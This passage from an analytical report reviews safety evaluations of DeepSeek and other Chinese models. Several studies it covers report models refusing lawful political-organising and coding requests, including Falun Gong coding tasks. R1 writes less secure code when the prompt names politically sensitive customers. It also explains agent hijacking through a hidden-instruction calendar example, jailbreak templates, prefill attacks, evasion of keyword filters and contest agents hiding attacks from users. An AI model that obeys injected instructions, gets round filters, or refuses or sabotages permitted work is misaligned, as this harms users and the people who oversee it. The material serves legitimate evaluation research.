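Because most of the early tests used English, Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom (2025) tested DeepSeek's models in Chinese for *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They cite critical reports on R1 by Cisco and by the security firms Enkrypt AI, Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs. Enkrypt AI had also found that R1 tended to write insecure code, a fault that later research linked to politically sensitive words in the request.

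The team used CHiSafetyBench, which it had built around TC260-003, the standard then in force for the filing. The first part of the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content across all five categories of the standard. The second part tests whether the model declines risky questions about discrimination and "violation of values", the benchmark's name for the socialist core values category. The team ran both parts on R1 and on DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model of December 2024, and compared the results with those of older Chinese models from four families, including Qwen1.5.

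| Multiple-choice accuracy | R1 | V3 | Best of the ten older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 50.2% | 67.0% | 86.5% |
| Violation of values | 64.9% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Commercial violations | 89.4% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Violations of others' rights | 86.8% | 87.3% | 96.3% |
| Sensitive services | 94.9% | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| Overall | 71.4% | 84.2% | 91.1% |

The paper gives R1's overall accuracy as 71.14% in the text but 71.41% in the table. The differences the team calculates from R1's accuracy match the table's figure.

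R1 did badly on discrimination and values, and best on sensitive services such as medical information. In one values example, about a reef in the South China Sea that China claims, R1 chose none of the options and gave what the team calls a safe response. If the scoring treated such replies as wrong, R1 lost some of its points on values through evasion rather than a failure to recognise the risk.

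The refusal questions support this reading. R1 declined 94.0% of the questions on values, more than any other model in the comparison, but only 32.0% of the questions on discrimination. V3 declined 86.5% and 23.9%, respectively. Across both categories, R1 declined 67.6%, V3 declined 59.8%, and the best model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, declined 77.7%.

The paper also reports that R1 had a harm rate, the share of answers with harmful content, of zero. This can't be compared directly with Cisco's 100%, because the Chinese test used no jailbreak algorithm, asked about other subjects and graded answers differently. The zero also depends on a narrow idea of harm. In one of the paper's examples, R1 suggests ways to bring about age discrimination through workplace or social culture, which Zhang and colleagues call a failure to identify the risk.

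None of the 14 models in this part of the test had an overall refusal rate near the 95% that the filing requires, though they might still have passed on their providers' own questions. R1's figures are consistent with its developer having trained it heavily on political content and much less on discrimination.

### DeepSeek's own evaluation

DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) in *Nature* eight months after releasing the model's weights. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes it as the first peer-reviewed study of the model. The safety results are in the paper's supplement. DeepSeek collected some of the scores for comparison in April 2025, so at least part of this evaluation took place after R1's release.

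The supplement describes the system-level safeguard on DeepSeek's own service, which the company calls its risk control system. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. It sends only matching messages to DeepSeek-V3, together with R1's answers and a set of safety rules. V3 checks each answer against the rules, and the system retracts the exchange if V3 finds a violation.

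For the main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. The subjects fall under discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. They include hacking and threats to national security, but none covers CBRN weapons specifically. GPT-4o graded each answer as unsafe, safe (relevant, with suitable warnings) or a rejection. DeepSeek checked a sample of the grades against human judgement and found over 95% agreement.

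The company then repeated the test with jailbreaks. It combined the questions at random with instructions from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates.

| Share of answers | Unsafe, direct request | Rejected, direct request | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
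| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

DeepSeek's own figures support the critics. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbroken questions, more than twice the rate of any other model in the table. Cisco's 100% came from a different list and a stronger search, but R1 hardly resisted jailbreaks in either test.

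The missing filter, which DeepSeek-AI blames for the weakness of open models, explains only part of that weakness. It can't account for the gap between R1 and two other Chinese open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and V3, which DeepSeek describes as lacking a filter too. Qwen2.5 did about as well as GPT-4o, whose results include any safeguards that OpenAI runs around it. V3 did somewhat worse than both, but much better than R1.

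Training is a more likely explanation. R1 and V3 share a base model, so the difference comes from what DeepSeek did afterwards. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used preference-based rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and attributed R1's harmful answers to the lack of extensive safety training.

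Cisco may therefore have been right that something in R1's training weakened its safeguards. The comparison with V3 can't show whether the cause was the reasoning training or too little safety training alongside it. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, but its low rates don't settle the question because they include the effect of any filters OpenAI ran. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* points to another risk of better reasoning, reporting that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on small open models from Google and Meta.

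### Where the friendlier figures come from

DeepSeek-AI describes R1's safety as comparable to that of other leading models, and reports an average score over six public benchmarks of 95.0% with risk control and 85.9% without it. Only the HarmBench score differs between the two averages, falling from 89.3% to 35.0%. DeepSeek took four of the other five scores from an independent platform and reports a single value for each. The lower average may therefore overstate how well the weights alone would score.

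The HarmBench score also helps explain Cisco's result. Bare R1 gave unsafe answers to 65% of the requests. DeepSeek lists this score separately from its jailbreak test, so the requests may have been direct. If they were, Cisco's algorithm had to turn safe answers into unsafe ones for only about a third of the list. Cisco reported no baseline with direct requests that could confirm this.

Many of those unsafe answers were not dangerous. DeepSeek found that R1 did poorly on intellectual property, for example by supplying song lyrics when asked. The visible reasoning also added to the number of unsafe answers. When DeepSeek hid it and graded only the final answer, the safety score without risk control rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. R1 evidently wrote objectionable material quite often in its reasoning, which anyone who runs the weights can read, and then gave an acceptable answer.

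In the supplement, DeepSeek also calls the safety of the bare weights "moderate", based on direct requests in 50 languages. R1 scored 74.2% on these without risk control and 85.9% with it, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none, so a model that rejected every question would have scored 80%. The bare weights gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about crime, the highest rate of any model in the comparison, although DeepSeek praises R1's handling of such questions. With risk control, the rate was 6.6%.

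### Testing a service and testing weights

With the same weights, questions and jailbreaks, the unsafe rate was 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it. Testers could therefore have accurately rated R1 one of the safest models of its time under jailbreaks if they used only a service with this filter, or one of the least safe if they used a download.

The filter did not make R1 any better at judging requests. The service rejected 87.3% of jailbroken questions and gave a safe, relevant answer to only about 8%. It gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of jailbroken questions, compared with 8.5% of direct ones. Jailbreak templates are often long and full of suspicious wording, so they probably matched the keyword list more often than plain questions.

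An attacker who knows about such a list can try to avoid it. DeepSeek's test used ready-made templates and did not let an attacker adapt to the filter over repeated attempts. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, a commentary on a site run by the journal's publisher, calls the safety evaluation thorough but objects that its tests are all static and cannot detect new attacks that real users will invent. The 4.3% is best read as the success rate for known attacks. A search like Cisco's, aimed at the service and its filter together, might well have succeeded more often.

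A score for a service also goes out of date faster than a score for the weights, because DeepSeek can change the service's keywords or safety rules at any time, while copies of the January 2025 weights stay the same. DeepSeek recommended that developers who deploy R1 build a similar risk control system, but they can run the model without one.

The choice between testing the service and testing the weights also matters for the filing, whose 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output. On DeepSeek's own questions, 74.8% of R1's answers were not unsafe without risk control, compared with 91.5% with it. If the filing had used those questions, only the service would have passed. The filing uses different questions and rules, so these figures are not evidence that R1 failed its assessment or should have. The 85.9% jailbreak figure would not have counted, because the filing has no jailbreak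 test.

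## The US government's 2025 report on DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, in the same month as DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, CAISI published a 69-page evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models: GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss. Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance. Others covered security, safeguards and the models' tendency to repeat Chinese government narratives.

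NIST's own summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, contains the two figures that most accounts repeat. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on American frontier models. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the other two DeepSeek models it tested presumably did worse.

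### The jailbreak figures

In *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, Ticong (2025) reports that the requests covered phishing, malware and other restricted uses, and that the jailbreaks were public. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, which mostly fit NIST's numbers. NIST's 8% looks like an average of the American scores, and its 94% is the score of DeepSeek's best model. The one-point difference between that score and the bottom of Ticong's DeepSeek range could come from rounding or a slightly different count. If R1-0528 scored 94% and was the best of the three, the May update improved on the original R1 by at most six points.

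NIST's summary doesn't give the number of requests. CAISI's 2026 hacking test has 30, but the 2025 test must have used a different number or tried requests more than once, because one try at each of 30 requests can't produce a rate of 94% (28 successes make 93% and 29 make 97%). The exact number matters little here, because even with 20 requests the standard error of each rate would be about five or six points, and the gap between the rates is 86 points.

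NIST writes that R1-0528 "responded to" the requests, a looser description than the "fully compliant" grade CAISI used in 2026. Ticong describes DeepSeek's answers as detailed, so the model probably did more than agree to help, but neither account shows whether a criminal could have used the answers. The summary also doesn't give the response rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, so it is hard to tell how much of the 94% came from the jailbreak and how much from requests that R1-0528 would have answered anyway.

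Using a public jailbreak also favors hosted services, because OpenAI or Anthropic can add its wording to a filter once it circulates. The 8% therefore applies to a known attack, and a new one might have succeeded more often against the American services.

### How agent hijacking works

Hijacking is possible because an AI agent's model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent retrieves as one stream of text. Nothing reliably marks an email or a web page as information rather than instructions, so an attacker who can put text where the agent will find it can try to give the agent orders.

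Suppose an office worker asks an agent to list the day's meetings. The agent opens the calendar, which contains an invitation from an outsider with instructions hidden in its description. A model that treats the description as information will just list the meetings, but one that follows the instructions might forward a login code to a stranger before listing the meetings as usual. A model trained only to refuse harmful requests from users may not recognise the attack, because the user asked for nothing harmful.

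CAISI tested this with AgentDojo, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). AgentDojo is a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task planted in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The phishing emails are sent only within the simulation.

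CAISI had worked on the framework before it tested DeepSeek. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how CAISI staff fixed bugs and added three kinds of malicious task: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out a user's files in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing messages to everyone the user is due to meet.

They tested these on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model then among the best at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of cases. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack worked in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked well in the other three settings.

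In another experiment, CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when one success in 25 attempts was enough. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The smaller rise shows that some tasks worked often and others hardly at all. CAISI argues for reporting each task separately because the damage differs too. An agent counts as hijacked whether it sends a harmless email to a stranger or runs a stranger's program.

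### The rates behind the ratio

A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. If NIST divided one average by the other, the American models' average was at most about 8.3%, because no rate can exceed 100%. Press accounts give absolute rates for two of the malicious tasks. The phishing figures come from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, an unsigned article and the weakest of these sources.

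| Test | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek | American models | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% | about 12 | NIST |
| Hijacking, average | R1-0528 | not given | not given | 12 | NIST |
| Hijacking, two-factor login codes | "R1" | 37% | 4% | about 9 | Ticong |
| Hijacking, phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (leading model only) | undefined | Daily Security Review |

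The jailbreak ratio is also about 12, but this is a coincidence, and the two ratios reflect quite different behavior. R1-0528 answered nearly every jailbroken request, whereas the DeepSeek agents ignored the attacker more often than they obeyed on the two hijacking tasks with known rates.

Even a 4% success rate is far too high for attacks on an agent that handles someone's email. An attacker would need 25 attempts on average to obtain a login code at that rate, and fewer than three at 37%. Repeated attempts also reduce the relative difference between the models. If attempts were independent, at least one of 25 would succeed about 64% of the time against a model with a 4% rate, and almost always against one with a 37% rate. The American models would then be only about a third less likely to give up a code. CAISI's experiment with repeated attempts suggests that real attempts are not independent,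 so 64% is probably too high.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Ticong reports that CAISI ran all the models from local weights. This can't be right for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, whose developers have never published the weights. CAISI could test them only as services or with the developers' help. DeepSeek's models probably ran from downloaded weights, as in CAISI's 2026 tests. In those later tests, the American models kept their filters, while the Chinese models had none.

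Filters may account for some of the gap CAISI measured between R1-0528 and the American models, 94% against 8%. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test of R1, turning on the company's filter made nearly as large a difference. The two tests used different questions and jailbreaks, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek's own app would have matched GPT-5, but CAISI's gap is a poor estimate of the difference in refusal training.

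The result for gpt-oss is the best check on this, because it is American and its weights are public. Neither NIST nor Ticong gives it a separate score. But if the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss can't have answered more than about 34% of the requests, even if the other three refused every one. If Ticong's range also covers all four, gpt-oss answered 12% or less. Either figure would be far below DeepSeek's and would show that an open-weight model can resist a common jailbreak. It is unclear whether the figures cover all four, because NIST compares DeepSeek with "reference" models on jailbreaks and with "frontier" models on hijacking without listing the models in either group.

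The missing filters are a more serious objection to the hijacking results, because the person running the model is the victim and has a strong reason to add filters, limit what the agent can do, or require approval before it sends anything. These figures are for a DeepSeek agent without such protections, and a careful company could make its agent safer by adding them.

### "Adversary AI"

Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and NIST lists the capabilities of "adversary AI systems" among the things CAISI must assess.

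South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) presented the phrase as the report's description of Chinese models in general. On NIST's page, the phrase appears in Lutnick's statement and the description of CAISI's duties, while the key findings name only DeepSeek. A reaction quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) made an equally broad claim, that the evaluation confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert". CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, with no Qwen or Kimi models in the comparison, and its American models came from only two companies.

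The most detailed criticism comes from Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" models such as Dolphin and opposes most built-in restrictions. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Several of his objections concern the tests themselves.

Hartford accuses NIST of failing to distinguish between three ways of using DeepSeek: the company's own service, another company's service and a private copy. Only the first sends data to DeepSeek's servers in China. This is a fair criticism of Lutnick's broad warning, but it doesn't affect the hijacking result. Hartford suggests running the weights at home and monitoring the network to see that no data leaves the machine. That works for a model that only writes text, but an agent with access to email and a web browser can send data out through those tools, and a hijacked agent may do so on an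 attacker's instructions wherever its weights are stored.

Hartford also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody can reproduce. This is true of some benchmarks, and it matters for the jailbreak figures. The objection applies less to the hijacking tests, because AgentDojo is public and CAISI has published its improvements to it, so outsiders can at least run the same kind of test.

Hartford is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since gpt-oss was one of the four American models. He is right that Llama and Mistral were missing. Including Llama might have narrowed the gap, since it did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. Hartford also calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He gives no figures, but his remark could be consistent with a low score from CAISI, since a model can resist one public jailbreak and be vulnerable to another.

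He also complains that CAISI left out older American models, whose results might have shown that DeepSeek was behind but not unusually dangerous. CAISI's January experiment comes close to this comparison. Testers hijacked one of the most resistant American models of late 2024 in 81% of cases after designing attacks for it. That is higher than either DeepSeek rate in the table, though the attacks were different.

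Hartford attributes DeepSeek's weak resistance to jailbreaks to lower spending on safety training. This would explain the result, and it is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used preference-based rewards only briefly when training R1.

CAISI partly explains the discrepancy that Lambert and Brand found in its programming scores. According to Daily Security Review, it acknowledges that developers' own scores were often higher, especially in software engineering, and attributes this to chance and to differences in agent set-up, token budgets and tools. It also describes its findings as preliminary and limited to the areas tested. The findings were soon out of date as well, because DeepSeek had released an experimental version of V3.2 the same week, as Tom's Hardware points out.

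### Thirteen models, all hijacked

In a later public contest, people tried to hijack a wider range of models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results. The contest offered $40,000 in prizes and ran on a platform owned by Gray Swan, an AI security company. CAISI, UK AISI and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta worked on the study. The 13 models included the Chinese models Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL and one from DeepSeek.

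The 464 participants worked through 41 scenarios: 18 with agents using online tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents operating a computer screen. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final reply. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, and a grading model judged the reply.

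Of about 272,000 attempts to hijack the models, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models all fell between them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both closed American models, and their rates differ 17-fold, more than the 12-fold difference CAISI reported between R1-0528 and the American models.

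CAISI's 2025 comparison included no Google model. Adding one as weak as Gemini 2.5 Pro turned out to be would have raised the American average and lowered the ratio. The "twelve times" figure therefore applies to particular OpenAI and Anthropic models, not to American AI in general.

The contest results can't be used to calculate a corrected ratio. The rates are low partly because they count every failed experiment by every participant, including beginners. Participants chose which models to attack and how often, although random aliases kept them from picking a model by name. Most models also ran with their reasoning switched off, which matters for a comparison with R1-0528, a reasoning model. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because real attackers usually know much less about their target.

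Retesting the successful attacks on other models gave some support to CAISI's view that models differ in robustness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. This pattern would be hard to explain if the rankings had come only from where participants spent their effort. Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

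But strong enough attacks can almost erase the differences between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 frontier models. The organisers turned the results into a benchmark on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested, so no model could be 12 times as easy to hijack as another on that test.

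## Refusal and slant on political subjects

CAISI's September 2025 report also covered politics. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP [Chinese Communist Party] narratives" as the American models. The filing process for Chinese developers tests politics more closely than any other subject, partly with a bank of questions that the model must refuse, so they have good reason to train for it. University groups and security firms have since studied what the models refuse, what they distort, and how much of this behavior is present in the downloaded models.

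### How CAISI scores an answer

CAISI asks a model questions from a fixed set and checks which Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points each answer agrees with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of talking points the model aligns with.

NIST calls the results "censorship rates", but the score mostly measures slant. It is the share of the talking points attached to a question that the answer repeats. If a question about Taiwan has four talking points and the answer repeats one, the answer scores 25%. A flat refusal agrees with none of them, so on a literal reading of the definition it scores zero. An average of 25% over the whole set could mean that every answer repeated a quarter of the points, or that a quarter of the answers repeated all of them and the rest repeated none.

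Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. By these figures, V3.1 repeated about twice as many talking points as the American models in English and at least four times as many in Chinese. NIST doesn't say which models and languages it used to calculate its "four times" figure.

Answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese result was level with that of R1-0528, which NIST calls the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. CAISI also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B in this comparison, and it presumably scored lower if R1-0528 was the most censored.

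NIST warns against comparing Kimi's 26% slant figure with V3.1's 12%, because CAISI added questions and talking points between the two reports. CAISI has also not used the measure for every model. NIST lists five domains for CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

### What the models refuse

The most careful academic comparison is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which Pan and Xu published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. The results therefore show how the models handle subjects known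 to be sensitive, not how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek also had the highest share of completely wrong answers, about 22%, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. Some wrong answers disputed the question and others left out the main fact. A few were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

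Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so only the DeepSeek figures are of much use in judging the models in this report. Pan and Xu also counted refusals by searching short answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so a response that fluently recited the official position would count as an answer.

Such recitals were normal for R1. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) set out to collect questions that R1 refuses and other models don't. They started afresh because the one existing collection they found, with 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Party, contained many harmful requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83% of the collection too. A tester who counted R1's refusals on that list would have mistaken ordinary caution for political censorship.

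The team took its topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and gathered questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. It discarded every question that any of three American models treated as unsafe, then kept the roughly 10,030 remaining questions that R1 censored. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and produced a stock passage favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases, and refused outright in the other 2.7%.

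Naseh and colleagues selected their original questions because R1 censored them, so its censorship rate on them in English is necessarily 100%. Two further tests are more informative. The team had another model write 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 subjects, without selecting for censorship. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The Great Leap Forward was among the least censored subjects, at 67%. The team also translated the original questions, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

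Naseh and colleagues found that R1 avoided questions about as often in English as in Chinese, whereas CAISI found large gaps between the two languages for V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The two studies tested different models and used different measures. CAISI counts points of agreement, while Naseh and colleagues count any answer that avoids the question.

A newer study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of politics from general caution more cleanly. It tested ten models, including Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max and a DeepSeek model, on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Versions of each request differed only in the place names and the word for the government, so that they concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China.

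The models also refused requests to organise people more readily than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned activity supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often allowed criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. But the models were less selective than the human censors and also refused some criticism that involved no organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify requests instead of helping with them, they could tell criticism from organising.

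### In the weights or in the service

A user of a Chinese chatbot may run into two separate obstacles, and the company's filter is the easier one to observe. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded the traffic between a browser and five chat services in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. The table shows how many questions each service's filter blocked at least once.

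| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 (74%) | 61 (76%) | 66 (83%) |
| Kimi | 37 (46%) | 39 (49%) | 41 (51%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 (35%) | 30 (38%) | 30 (38%) |
| Qwen | 16 (20%) | 24 (30%) | 22 (28%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 (4%) | 5 (6%) | 6 (8%) |

These figures leave out refusals by the model itself, so Doubao's low score doesn't show that it answers political questions freely. Some filters blocked the question before it reached the model, while others deleted the answer after the model had written it. When asked who leads China, the Qwen model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the service replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content.

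Filtering can depend on how a program connects to a model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on company reports and found that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own API but answered all 20 when they went through an intermediary to the same company's servers. Eight of the refused questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing sensitive. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, but the study tested them only through DeepSeek's own service, so it can't show whether downloaded copies would also have refused.

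The other obstacle is in the weights. Naseh and colleagues report that R1's behaviour persists when people run the model privately. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a recurring pattern in a model's internal activity, in both Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. A host's filter can't put such a pattern inside a model. The paper also describes a test of 30 neutrally worded questions, written to measure the feature's effect on the output.

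*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive subjects. R1 differed clearly from a group of mostly Western models, but the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. If the behaviour is in the weights, Amazon's copy should show it too, but Amazon's set-up may explain the difference. R1 usually censors by skipping its reasoning, so a host that makes the model reason before every answer could remove most of the effect without changing the weights. Naseh and colleagues found a similar effect when they used a prefill attack, which begins the model's reasoning for it. R1 then gave full answers to 97.86% of the questions it had censored.

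Further training can also remove the censorship. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored subjects, and its version censored none of the 10,030 questions. Political refusals are therefore as easy to remove from a downloaded model as refusals about crime.

In newer models, refusals still come from both the model and the API that serves it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models help with information operations, meaning organised attempts to sway opinion. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on harmless claims but 18% of those based on claims critical of China. Between the same two sets of requests, compliance fell by 55 percentage points for V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3. It fell by less than 10 points for ten of the nineteen models, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China. Moonshot's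 API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts sent to Kimi K3. If the benchmark counted those blocks as refusals, they account for at most 28 of the 64 points, and the rest came from the model.

The benchmark is meant to give higher scores to models that decline to spread propaganda, so a model that avoids all criticism of China gets a higher safety score than it should. The same problem could affect any safety score that includes political requests.

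### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an effect that, unlike a refusal, a user could easily miss. The American security company gave 50 programming tasks to the full R1 model and added a few irrelevant words about the customer to the standing instructions, for example that the code was for a bank based in Taiwan. It tried 121 variations, including one with no added words, and ran each task five times per variation. A second model graded the code for security flaws. CrowdStrike used the raw weights to rule out any filter.

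Without added political terms in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open-weight model in the same test, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is a relative increase of 43%, or about 8 percentage points.

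The 8-point difference for Tibet is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination produced 250 pieces of code, so the difference has a standard error of nearly 4 points if the answers are independent. That would be fairly convincing for a single comparison, but CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons with the baseline and highlighted what seems to be the largest difference. Chance alone could produce one or two differences that large. The stronger evidence is that CrowdStrike found statistically significant rises for several politically sensitive terms, including Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) and Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region), though it describes no correction for the number of comparisons.

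The grading adds some doubt. CrowdStrike compared its grading model's grades with a person's on 85 answers and found 91% accuracy. Random errors would tend to hide a difference rather than create one, but a grader that reacted to the political words could create one, and the article doesn't mention hiding those words from it.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built a working site with an administrator's page that anyone could open. The company repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the sites, R1 stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. A request for a football fan club's site produced milder flaws. The test compares only two requests, and CrowdStrike chose the first because it contained several known triggers.

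R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. In these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, occasionally after noting that the group was sensitive and deciding to focus on the technical side, and then replied that it couldn't help. No filter was running, so the refusals came from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write bad code for particular groups. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, an unintended side effect in which training a model on a narrow behaviour changes how it behaves on unrelated tasks. Training R1 to favour the Party's positions may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which may have made its code worse. CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to determine the cause.

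Results from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a smaller model trained on R1's answers, make the explanation harder to accept as it stands. CrowdStrike found the same damage to code in this model, often more severe, but Naseh and colleagues found that it censored only 0.15% of their 10,030 questions. The smaller model could have picked up a side effect of R1's training from R1's answers, but it is odd for the political refusals to almost vanish while the damage to the code grows.

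CrowdStrike's triggers included the Islamic State, which nearly every model has learned to treat as bad and which has little to do with Chinese politics. If R1 also wrote worse code for the Islamic State as a customer, the cause would be a general reaction to disliked groups, which other companies' models might share. CrowdStrike published no separate figure for that trigger.

### Did the filing cause it?

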